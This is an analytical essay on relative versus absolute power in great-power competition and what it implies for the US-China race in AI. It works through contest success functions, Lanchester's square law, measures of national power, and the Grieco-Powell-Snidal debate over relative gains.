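# Relative and Absolute Power in Great-Power Competition, and What They Imply for Keeping an AI Advantage

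## The argument from relative power to an AI race

Relative power is a state's capability compared with a rival's. Absolute power is what a state can do or destroy, regardless of any rival. A country that doubles its fleet while an equally strong rival triples its own gains absolute power but loses relative power. Many of those who want the United States to build and field artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as it can argue that relative power matters more than absolute power in a rivalry between great powers. US officials have made this argument publicly several times since 2025, in versions that differ more than they first appear to.

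President Donald Trump signed the broadest version of this argument, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on 23 January 2025. Section 2 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order defines artificial intelligence but not "dominance". Trump also told agencies to review everything they had done under the previous administration's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The plan, published that July, opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors who reject the idea of a race, quote this opening in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

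The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, applied the policy to the armed forces in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly board with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute, and told his staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, so Hegseth was accepting some chance that the systems his forces use will not fully pursue those aims.

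Trump gives the shortest version of the argument. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should put the brakes on. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether he agreed, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). On 29 September he promised never to stifle the technology and added that "we're leading by a lot" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The same day he spoke of a contest with a winner and a loser and perhaps no second place (Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство*, 2026).

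Hegseth describes a race with no foreseeable end, in which a force does well by staying faster than the other side, while Trump describes a race that one side wins and everybody else loses. Someone could accept Hegseth's view without Trump's, because staying a year ahead of a rival can be useful even if no one ever wins outright.

### Great powers, anarchy and deterrence

Great powers are the few states strong enough to hold their own in a major war against any other state. No government stands above them to protect them from attack or make them obey a court. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. The term doesn't imply disorder, and an anarchic world can stay peaceful for decades. But each state has to provide for its own safety, and none can be sure how a stronger neighbour will later use its strength, whatever that neighbour intends today.

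This leads to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond. Suppose a country builds missile defences purely to protect its cities. Its rival now has to consider that the country could attack first and then stop whatever the rival fired back, so the rival builds more missiles. This can happen even if neither government wants war. AI may make the dilemma worse because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and note that two sides could go to war each believing it had a good chance of winning.

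Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Between nuclear states, it depends on second-strike capability, which means having nuclear forces, such as missiles on submarines the enemy cannot find, that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. A state with far fewer warheads than its rival can deter that rival if enough of them survive, so it may not need to be the stronger party to be safe. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry a sufficiently advanced AI could undo deterrence by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by running a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts.

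### What an AI advantage consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers make such models by training very large programs on very large amounts of data. The main physical input is computing power, or compute, which requires specialised chips, data centres to house them, and electricity. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why compute now matters to governments. According to the so-called scaling laws, a model's performance rises at a predictable rate as its developers add size, data and compute. Many leaders of frontier companies expect this to continue, though other researchers are more sceptical. If it does, a country can to some extent improve its models by spending more.

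An AI advantage may mean better models or more compute, and the size of the lead depends on which is measured. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. By his figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, and China had 15 percent. These figures are more than a year old.

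Wider military use is a separate matter, because a country can have the best models in the world and keep them out of its army. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, thinks his department has historically under-deployed AI. Most of Hegseth's memorandum is about closing that gap. He wants to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, and he claims that the United States has an advantage in its two decades of operational data from combat, which no other military can replicate. He treats the United States as already leading in the integration of AI and needing to build on that lead.

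### The five steps

Officials seldom set out the whole argument. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. A state's security depends on its relative power.
2. Fielding advanced AI before its rivals do raises a state's relative power.
3. The lead lasts, or the state can turn it into something that lasts.
4. The gain outweighs the costs and dangers of racing.
5. So a state should race to get ahead and stay ahead.

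In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) similarly takes apart a narrower argument, the case for dropping AI regulation to win the race. He finds that it assumes that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed deployment takes away. The first and third assumptions correspond to steps 3 and 4. The second has no counterpart in the list, because a government can also race by spending more while keeping its rules.

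**Step 1: security depends on relative power.** Anarchy supports this claim but does not prove it. If a state has only itself to rely on, whether its forces are adequate depends on how strong its rivals are. Five hundred tanks are a strong force against a neighbour with fifty but a weak one against a neighbour with five thousand. On this view, a state becomes less secure when a rival grows stronger, even if its own forces stay the same. Some theorists therefore expect states to turn down bargains that enrich both sides but enrich the other side more. Step 1 would be false if a state were safe once its own forces reached a certain level, however much stronger its rival became.

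**Step 2 is that fielding AI first raises relative power.** Fielding a capability means putting it into service with trained units, rather than inventing or demonstrating it. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has made this claim. The National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* paraphrases him as saying that the nation at the forefront of AI would become the leading military power.

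The Department of War memorandum gives more detail on how that might happen. One of its seven priority projects is to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, in battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to individual strikes. Another is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years". A third is for simulations in which units can work out how to fight opponents who also have AI. In each case the expected benefit is largely speed, because a force that decides and adapts faster can act before its opponent has adjusted to the previous move. Step 2 would be false if advanced AI added little to what armed forces can do, or if a state that waited and copied others gained just as much.

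**Step 3: the lead lasts, or can be turned into something that lasts.** Abiri lists the reasons supporters of a race usually give for expecting the lead to last. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, which few competitors can afford. The leader can restrict exports of the most advanced chips. Customers who have built one company's model into their software find it expensive to switch. Arbel and Tokson mention another possible mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system becomes good enough to improve itself, and the country that gets there first pulls further ahead with every round. They doubt that the returns would be large enough for this.

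The second half allows for a short lead that is used well. Abiri himself grants that a year of superiority might justify a sacrifice if the leader could use the year to secure its critical infrastructure, set dominant standards or make breakthroughs in defence. Rendall and colleagues recount that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States in 2024 to stay far enough ahead to use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Arbel and Tokson argue that a military race has no lasting winner unless the leader conquers its competitor, destroys its ability ever to do AI research, or forces it into permanent subordination with a credible threat of annihilation. They do not claim that policymakers have this in mind, and suspect that some have not thought that far ahead. Step 3 would be false if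 rivals caught up before the leader had turned its advantage into anything lasting.

**Step 4: the gain outweighs the costs and dangers.** Hegseth made a claim of this kind in his sentence about imperfect alignment, although he estimated neither risk. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that if the United States paused AI development, it might find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China).

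Rendall and colleagues weigh the case for racing against three dangers. A state that races may be overtaken anyway. The race may start a war, because it shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and makes each side fear that the balance of power is about to shift. Or people may lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are. How much of this risk a government will tolerate depends on how bad it thinks defeat would be. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

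The comparison also has to include the state's alternatives, such as agreeing with its rival that both will slow down. Otherwise, racing could add more security than danger and still be the worse choice, so the conclusion would not follow. Step 4 would be false if racing added more danger than security, or if an alternative left the state safer.

**Step 5: so a state should race.** The premises depend on one another. A ten-year lead could justify a good deal of risk, but a four-month lead could justify only a little, unless four months were enough to do something irreversible. Racing also involves both getting ahead, which a state can finish doing, and staying ahead, which it cannot. A country that already believes it is ahead, as the United States does, has only the second task left.

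Any government with the means to compete, not just the United States, could reason through the same five steps. Chinese leaders have used similar language. Abiri notes that Xi Jinping called in 2018 for China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. However, Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though they think it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

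## How relative and absolute power are measured

Even if security depends on relative power, analysts can measure relative power in several ways, and their choice can affect whether they conclude that the balance has changed. They can calculate the ratio of one state's strength to the other's, the difference between them, or each state's share of the total, or they can rank the states. Suppose state A has 100 units of strength, which might be warships or computing power, and state B has 80. A then has 1.25 times B's strength, a lead of 20 units, 56 percent of the total, and first place. If both states double their strength, the ratio, shares and ranking stay the same, but the difference doubles to 40 units.

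The ratio and the difference can also move in opposite directions. If A grows from 100 to 150 while B grows from 80 to 125, A's ratio to B falls from 1.25 to 1.2 even though its lead widens from 20 units to 25. A state's share of the total depends on every other state too. If A and B stay at 100 and 80 while a third state grows from zero to 120, A's share drops from 56 percent to 33 percent. Rank is the crudest measure because it ignores the size of the lead.

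According to Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States had five times China's performance in AI computing clusters. If both countries tripled their performance, the ratio would still be five to one, but the absolute gap would triple. People also state AI leads in months, and converting months into a ratio of capability requires an estimate of how fast capability grows.

Whether a government should watch the ratio of its strength to a rival's or the difference between them depends on which one determines results, such as its chance of winning a war. If both sides grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant while the difference widens, which should worry the weaker side only if its chance of winning depends on the difference.

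### Turning strength into a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, a formula that takes the strength of each side and gives its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these. The older one is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock had used to study how people compete for political favours. With strengths A and B, the first side's chance of winning is

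Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of strength, or how reliably the stronger side wins. At m = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so a side with 100 units against 80 wins 56 percent of the time. That rises to 71 percent at m = 4 and 90 percent at m = 10. As m falls towards 0, the contest approaches a coin toss.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a possible source of m. Suppose each side's performance is its stock of arms multiplied by a random factor, which might cover weather, surprise and blunders, and the side that performs better wins. For a suitable distribution of luck, this produces the ratio form, and m is higher when luck varies less. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the derivations of contest functions into four types and find that all four can lead to the class that includes the ratio form. These derivations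 give the formula good theoretical support, but they don't establish what m would be in a war fought with AI.

Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference form, in which the first side's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(k(B − A)))

Here exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets, and k has the same role as m in the ratio form. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that this formula results when luck adds to or subtracts from a side's strength instead of multiplying it. The table shows the results of both forms for three pairs of strengths, with m = 4 and k = 0.04.

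| Strengths | Ratio | Difference | A's share | A's chance, ratio form | A's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 | 1.25 | 20 | 56% | 71% | 69% |
| 200 and 160 (both double) | 1.25 | 40 | 56% | 71% | 83% |
| 200 and 180 (both add 100) | 1.11 | 20 | 53% | 60% | 69% |

Under the ratio form, a leader that wants to keep its odds has to match its rival's percentage growth. Under the difference form, it only has to add as many units as the rival does, which is much easier for a state that starts ahead.

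Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit idealised battles, in which the battlefield is uniform, both sides are fully informed and weapons stay fully effective. He thought the difference form would suit wars in which there are refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. He reasoned that a side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio form, whereas a country that surrenders usually keeps something, because finding and extracting all the spoils takes effort.

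In the difference form, too, a side's chance of winning rises fastest when the two sides are equal. With k at 0.04, moving from parity to a 20-unit lead adds 19 percentage points to that chance, while moving from a 60-unit lead to an 80-unit lead adds only about 4. Hirshleifer considered this true to military experience and cited the historian T. N. Dupuy's curves for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Those curves are generally steepest near equality, though slightly off it because, on Dupuy's reading, German units were more effective. If AI strength behaves similarly, a side trying to win a war has strong reason to gain or keep a narrow lead but little reason to widen a large one.

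The choice of form also affects whether rivals need to arm. Suppose two unarmed sides split a prize equally. Under the ratio form, either could take the whole prize by acquiring a single rifle, so mutual disarmament never holds if each side chooses its own arms and takes the other's as given. Under the difference form, a single rifle improves the odds only slightly, and arming may cost more than it gains. In Hirshleifer's example, with k at 0.04, disarmament holds for a prize worth up to 100 units of arms. With a larger prize, at least one side would arm. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" amounts to a claim that the prize is enormous, and a government that believes this claim has more reason to arm, whatever the prize is really worth.

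Hirshleifer gives a second example in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it more buys about 66 units of arms and the other buys none. The unarmed side still keeps about 7 percent of the prize, and it does better by submitting than by trying to keep up.

Both formulas treat the two sides alike, but in real wars the defender typically has an advantage, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent with a weight. Suppose the weight gives a defender a 60 percent chance of beating an equally strong attacker. At m = 1, a defender with 80 units then has about a 55 percent chance of beating an attacker with 100. At m = 4, the same weight raises the defender's chance only from 29 percent to 38 percent. So the more decisive strength is, the less a defensive advantage makes up for having less of it.

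In a version of the model that allows draws, a draw becomes less likely as the two sides' total strength grows, even if the ratio between them stays constant. Absolute strength therefore affects the outcome too, because a contest between two heavily armed rivals is more likely to produce a winner than one between two lightly armed rivals.

### Numbers, quality and Lanchester's square law

As m approaches infinity, luck no longer matters and the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer notes that this limiting case matches the best-known mathematical model of battle, which Frederick William Lanchester proposed in 1914. According to Johnson's *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (1990), Lanchester wanted to illustrate the principle of concentration, the old military advice to concentrate as much force as possible in one place.

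Suppose every unit can fire at any enemy unit and destroys enemies at a steady rate. A larger force then benefits twice, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If side A has A units, each with effectiveness a, and side B has B units, each with effectiveness b, then in a short interval side A loses units in proportion to b × B and side B loses them in proportion to a × A. So a × A² and b × B² fall by the same amount in every interval, and the difference between them stays constant. Under this square law, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

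When 100 units fight 80 equally effective ones, the squares of the two numbers differ by 3,600 (10,000 − 6,400). Once the smaller side has nothing left, the square of the number of survivors on the larger side must still be 3,600, so 60 units remain. The larger side has lost 40 units and destroyed 80. To fight to a draw, the smaller side would need units about 1.56 times as effective (10,000/6,400).

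The law gives a rough idea of what better AI could do for an outnumbered force. In *National Power After AI*, Daniels and Chang (2021), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), criticise analyses that picture AI as making aircraft, businesses and nations perhaps 10 percent faster and stronger. If AI made each unit 10 percent more effective, about 95 such units could hold off 100 ordinary ones, which offsets a shortfall of only 5 percent in numbers. A force outnumbered two to one would need units four times as effective as the enemy's, and a force outnumbered three to one would need units nine times as effective.

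An advantage in quality that is too small to win can still increase the enemy's losses. If the 80 units are 25 percent better than the 100, they still lose, but they leave the larger side with 45 survivors instead of 60.

AI could also help without improving each unit. If software let a country build cheap drones in place of crewed aircraft, it might field more units, which would add to its strength because the law squares the number of units. AI that helped commanders decide and move faster might also let a small force fight a large one a part at a time. Suppose the side with 80 units catches the 100 as two separate groups of 50. Under the law, it beats them one after the other and finishes with 37 units, the same number as if it had doubled the effectiveness of every unit and fought all 100 at once. Hegseth's project for AI agents in battle management aims for gains of this kind, although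 the law doesn't imply that AI would deliver them.

These figures depend on the law's strong assumptions that all units can reach each other, that no reinforcements arrive, and that the losing side fights to the last unit. Real armies usually retreat or surrender well before that. Lanchester also proposed a linear law for fighting in which a larger force cannot concentrate its fire, such as a series of duels. Under the linear law, the 100 units would finish with only 20 left, and the smaller side would need units just 1.25 times as effective to draw.

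The historical record gives the square law weak support. In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (2018) analyzes sixty land engagements from the Second World War and remarks that researchers had tested the equations little compared with the effort they put into the theory. Johnson reports mixed results from attempts to verify the square law and concludes that in most cases it has not stood up to scrutiny. Losses at Iwo Jima fit the square law very well, but they also fit many other equations very well, so they don't show that the square law is the correct one.

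The Dupuy Institute, which studies data on historical battles, compared combat from 1600 to 1900 with combat from 1904 to 1991 and found no significant change in how the ratio of forces related to the ratio of losses. Lanchester's argument that modern weapons made concentrated fire possible implies that this relationship should have changed. The institute also tested the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Only one of 628 data points was anywhere near the point where RAND's version of the rule predicts equal proportional losses.

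The square law is therefore useful as a warning of how quickly numbers could overwhelm a small advantage in quality, but it is less safe as a forecast, and 1.56 is too precise a figure to plan with. If real battles are closer to the linear law, quality can make up for more of a shortage in numbers than the square law implies.

### What to count

All these formulas start from a figure for each side's strength, which is often harder to get than to compare. Most estimates of national power rest on gross indicators such as population and gross domestic product (GDP). Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that these mislead and that analysts should use net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. The liabilities include what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its people, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholars' discussion of his book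 on American power. Beckley thinks leaving these costs out makes poor and populous countries, especially China and India, look stronger than they are.

Subtracting domestic upkeep from gross resources can change which country is ahead. Suppose A produces 100 units and uses 60 for upkeep at home, while B produces 80 and uses 30. A leads by 100 to 80 in gross resources, but B leads by 50 to 40 in net resources. Daniels and Chang expected China to exceed the United States in population and total economic size for the foreseeable future while remaining behind in GDP per person. Gross measures emphasise China's expected lead in size, while net measures give more weight to its lower GDP per person. A similar correction could apply to AI, because a country's total computing power includes chips that are busy serving customers, and its armed forces cannot use those chips without taking them away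 from those customers.

Even net resources are only inputs. In its Strategic Asia series, the research institute NBR distinguishes a country's resources from its national performance, which covers how well it converts them into physical and social products. Two countries with the same steel and engineers can build very different navies. Daniels and Chang cite the American strategist Andrew Marshall's comparison of Japan and the United States. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that challenged the American one in wartime. A much poorer country can therefore become a dangerous opponent, but since Japan lost, the example doesn't show that resources are unimportant.

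Daniels and Chang doubt that anyone will find a universal measure of power, because power depends on what a state is trying to do. An army that excels at high-intensity war may be poor at fighting insurgents. They define power as a state's relative capability to get what it wants in international affairs, so for them a figure for a state's strength means little without a specified opponent and task.

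Computing power has the same problem as a measure of military AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the belief that how dangerous an AI system is depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. It reports that Ukraine's forces use small models at scale, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. The paper also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, a task that depends more on having the right pictures than the largest data centre.

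Such cases show that some useful military AI needs little computing power. Frontier models may still add a lot, because planning a campaign or finding flaws in an enemy's software may need far more capability than recognising a ship. A five-to-one lead in computing clusters could therefore help a great deal with some military tasks and hardly at all with others.

### When an innovation devalues what a state already has

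Strength also changes when inventions alter what existing assets are worth. Daniels and Chang write that an innovation can add new elements of power. Railways made steel one, internal combustion engines did the same for oil, and nuclear weapons did so for uranium. An innovation can also change how much an old element counts, which they compare to changing a coefficient in an equation. For example, oceans protected a country less once its enemies had modern navies, as did armies in the field once those enemies had ballistic missiles.

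Finally, innovation affects what states try to get. Before the Industrial Revolution, conquering land was a primary way for a group to become richer and safer, because productivity grew slowly. Afterwards, a state could also grow by applying new technology at home. Land gained by one state is lost by another, but productivity can rise in both. An innovation may therefore change how much states have to compete, as well as who is winning.

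A change in how much each type of weapon counts can leave a state stronger in absolute terms but weaker in relative terms. Suppose A has 100 warships and B has 50 of the same type, and each then builds 20 ships of a new type that can do the work of three old ones. A can now do everything it could do before and more, so its absolute strength rises from 100 to 160. But suppose an old ship is worth only a quarter as much as before in a battle against a fleet that includes the new type. Against each other, A's fleet is now worth 85 (25 for its old ships and 60 for its new ones) and B's is worth 72.5. A's lead has fallen from two to one to less than 1.2 to one, although it built as many new ships as B. If B had built 25, it would have overtaken A. Critics of HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship Britain launched in 1906, feared it would devalue Britain's large existing fleet in a similar way.

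Fielding AI first does not necessarily raise a state's relative power. The state that owns the most tanks, crewed aircraft and large ships loses the most if AI makes them easier to find and destroy, even if it invented the AI. A new technology can also favour states that already have what it requires, as railways favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. In 2021 Daniels and Chang suggested that AI's need for data might favour authoritarian states that already keep extensive records on their populations, and that medium-sized powers sometimes adopt innovations faster than large ones. These are possibilities rather than findings, and they called their analysis a starting place.

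Even for a leader with a great deal to lose from the change, holding back on AI protects its older forces only if its rivals hold back too, because a rival's AI could devalue those forces just as much as the leader's own AI could.

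## When states care about relative gains

If a leader in AI wants its rivals to hold back too, it needs an agreement with them, and few agreements benefit everyone equally. A state's relative gain is how much its position changes, compared with another state's, as a result of a deal or development. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether states reject beneficial deals because the other side would gain more. Their dispute bears directly on step 1, because if a rival's larger gain seldom endangers a state, security depends less on relative power than advocates of racing assume.

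### The realist argument and Grieco's formula

Realists think that anarchy makes states compete even when they share interests. The Open University's free course *China and the USA* quotes Kenneth Waltz's classic statement of this view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wrote that even the prospect of large gains for both sides will not bring them to cooperate while "each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Suppose two countries open their markets to each other, and as a result one economy grows by 1 percent and the other by 3 percent. Both countries are richer, but if the second spends its extra income on its navy, the first may be less safe than before.

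Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, used this argument against neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane. They accept that anarchy makes cooperation difficult, but think that states can often achieve it, that international institutions help, and that the main obstacle is cheating. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood anarchy, because a partner can keep every promise and still become more dangerous. Suppose the United States and China agreed to share methods for making AI systems more reliable, and inspectors confirmed that both had shared everything. An American official who no longer worried about cheating could still fear that the methods had helped China's armed forces more than America's.

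Grieco expressed a state's attitude to such deals in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is how much the state values the deal, V is its own payoff and W is its partner's. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. At k = 0, the state considers only its own payoff. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to the state and 5 to its rival, and the state gets 0 if it walks away. At k = 1, U is 3 − 1 × (5 − 3) = 1, so the state accepts. At k = 2, U is 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1, so it refuses, even though the deal would have left it 3 units better off. It is indifferent at k = 1.5. More generally, a state with k = 1 accepts any deal in which its rival gains less than twice as much as it does, while a state with k = 2 accepts only if the rival gains less than 1.5 times as much.

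Grieco expected k to be higher with an old adversary than with an old ally, and higher on security than on economic issues. He also expected it to rise when a state was already in decline, or when the other side could easily turn its gains into power.

Even a state with a high k can accept a deal if its rival transfers some of the benefit to it. If the rival transfers 1 unit, both sides gain 4 and the state accepts at any k. At k = 2, any transfer larger than 0.2 is enough. So under Grieco's formula, concern for relative gains prevents a worthwhile deal only if the partners cannot even out the benefits. In a trade agreement, they can often do this with money. It is harder when one side's benefit is a better submarine, because the other side may think no sum makes up for it.

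The formula also implies that a state will sometimes accept a loss to hurt its rival. If a measure would make the state lose 1 unit and the rival lose 4, then at k = 1 the state values the measure at 2 and goes ahead. A country that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival makes a similar calculation, since it gives up income in the hope that the rival will lose more.

### The institutionalist reply

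Keohane and other institutionalists think that states often pursue absolute gains, meaning that they judge a deal by whether it leaves them better off than they would be without it. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) argue that institutions help states obtain such gains by providing information, making negotiation easier, making commitments more credible and giving governments an obvious point to agree on. They say their theory identifies the conditions under which cooperation can occur, and therefore also those under which realist claims are valid.

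Both camps rely on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller 2025) uses a version in which each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. Over three rounds, each side loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat. If the sides expect to keep playing, with no known last round, each can threaten to answer cheating with cheating, which can make cooperation the better choice for both.

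Miller objects that this threat assumes both sides will survive to the next round. A side that can eliminate its partner has no later rounds to worry about, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks realists and institutionalists were mostly arguing about what to assume states want, which evidence cannot settle. For instance, if a state refuses the deal worth 3 and 5, an observer cannot tell whether it dislikes being behind or expects the gap to lead to an attack.

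### Powell: circumstances instead of tastes

The political scientist Robert Powell showed that a state may refuse a deal because its rival would gain more, even if the state has no dislike of being behind. Earlier writers had generally explained the disagreement between realists and institutionalists by giving states different preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, kept the preferences fixed and changed the constraints that states face. The reasoning has four steps:

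1. Each state wants as much as it can get for itself over the whole game. It does not care in itself how much the other gets.
2. The states decide whether to cooperate, for example by lowering tariffs. One may gain more than the other and so become relatively stronger.
3. A state can then use force. Its relative strength affects what it can expect from fighting, and fighting is costly.
4. Each state foresees this when it decides whether to cooperate. If force is cheap enough for the other side to exploit its advantage, a relative loss now means an absolute loss later, so the state refuses. If force is too expensive to be worth using, the relative loss is harmless and the state accepts.

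An example with invented numbers has the same logic. States A and B start with 10 units each, and a deal would raise A to 13 and B to 15. Either can then attack. The winner takes all 28 units, and each side bears the cost of fighting whether it wins or loses. Suppose the chance of winning follows the ratio form of Hirshleifer's contest formulas, with the decisiveness of strength, m, set to 4. B has a 64 percent chance of winning, so it can expect 17.9 units from war, before costs, and 15 from peace. It attacks if the war would cost it less than 2.9 units.

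If war costs each side 2 units, B attacks after the deal, and A expects to end up with about 8.1 units (36 percent of 28, minus 2). Without the deal, A would keep its 10 units, because two equal states have nothing to gain on average from a costly war. So A refuses. If war costs each side 5 units, B stays at peace after the deal and A keeps its 13 units, so A accepts. A's preferences are the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the refusal might conclude that A has a high k.

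B loses from the refusal too. When the loss from war is 2 units, B would promise not to attack in return for the deal, since 15 units are better than 10. But once B has its 15 units, it can expect 15.9 by attacking, and no court will enforce its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The two sides could avoid it by splitting the gains evenly. Each would then have 14 units, and neither would gain by attacking, however small the loss from war.

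The cost below which B attacks also depends on how decisive strength is:

| Decisiveness of strength (m) | B's chance of winning after the deal | B attacks if war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0 (it never attacks) |
| 2 | 57% | 1.0 units |
| 4 | 64% | 2.9 units |
| 10 | 81% | 7.6 units |

At m = 1, B's larger gain does A no harm, even if war would destroy almost nothing. At m = 10, A can safely take the deal only if war would be quite destructive. Someone who believes that AI will make small differences in strength decisive therefore has more reason to worry about relative gains, unless war would already be so destructive that neither side would start one. The obvious reason to expect that much destruction in a war between great powers is nuclear retaliation.

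The right policy depends on whether the concern comes from tastes or circumstances. If the American government simply could not bear China gaining more, only evening out the gains would persuade it to cooperate. If the concern comes from circumstances, either government can reduce it by making an attack less rewarding, perhaps through stronger defences or forces that survive a first strike. Miller reads a later Powell article, from 1994, as making the same point about the whole debate. On this reading, theorists had treated how much a state cares about relative gains as a cause, when it is an effect of the state's security environment.

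Miller himself goes further, following R. Harrison Wagner. He argues that all gains are relative when states bargain over something they can divide, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. The argument fits territorial disputes but is less convincing for deals that create something new. If A and B cooperate and keep the peace, both end up with more than 10 units, and they can quarrel over how to divide the extra without either losing what it started with.

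### Snidal: the number of states

All these examples involve only two states. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains does impede cooperation between two states, and that it gives theorists a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But the concern has much less effect if the states would not have been in a prisoner's dilemma on absolute gains alone, and even less when there are more than two competitors.

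An extension of Grieco's formula shows one reason. Suppose A compares its own gain with the average gain of all its rivals, and a third state, C, takes no part in the deal. B gains 5 and C gains nothing, so the average is 2.5, less than A's gain of 3. A now values the deal at 3 + 0.5k and accepts it no matter how high k is. It falls 2 units behind B but pulls 3 units ahead of C. If A keeps refusing such deals while other states accept them, it will fall behind those states.

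Third countries can also make refusal pointless. Suppose A refuses the deal and C takes its place, so that B still gains 5 and A gains nothing. If A compares itself only with B and has k = 2, it values this result at −10 and the original deal at −1. A would do better to accept, or to persuade C to refuse as well. A government that wants to deny a rival some technology therefore needs the other countries that could supply it to cooperate.

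The contest over frontier AI looks closer to Snidal's two-state case than to his case with many competitors. By Segal's figures, the United States and China together had about 90 percent of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025. American officials also talk about China far more than about any other competitor. An official considering an arrangement with China would probably care little that it could help the United States gain on France.

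Allies also change the comparison. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, but also worth 4 to American allies. If the United States can count on those allies in a crisis, its side gains 7 to China's 5, so the agreement favors the American bloc even though China gains more than the United States alone. If it cannot count on them, the gains to compare are again 3 and 5. Within an alliance, members should worry little if one gains more than the others, because they don't expect it to attack them. Snidal concluded that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate international politics, even though they are not enough to support the general realist case against cooperation. In AI, that pattern could be close cooperation inside each bloc and much less between them.

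### The exchange of 1993

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these points in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid realist arguments he should have confronted. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

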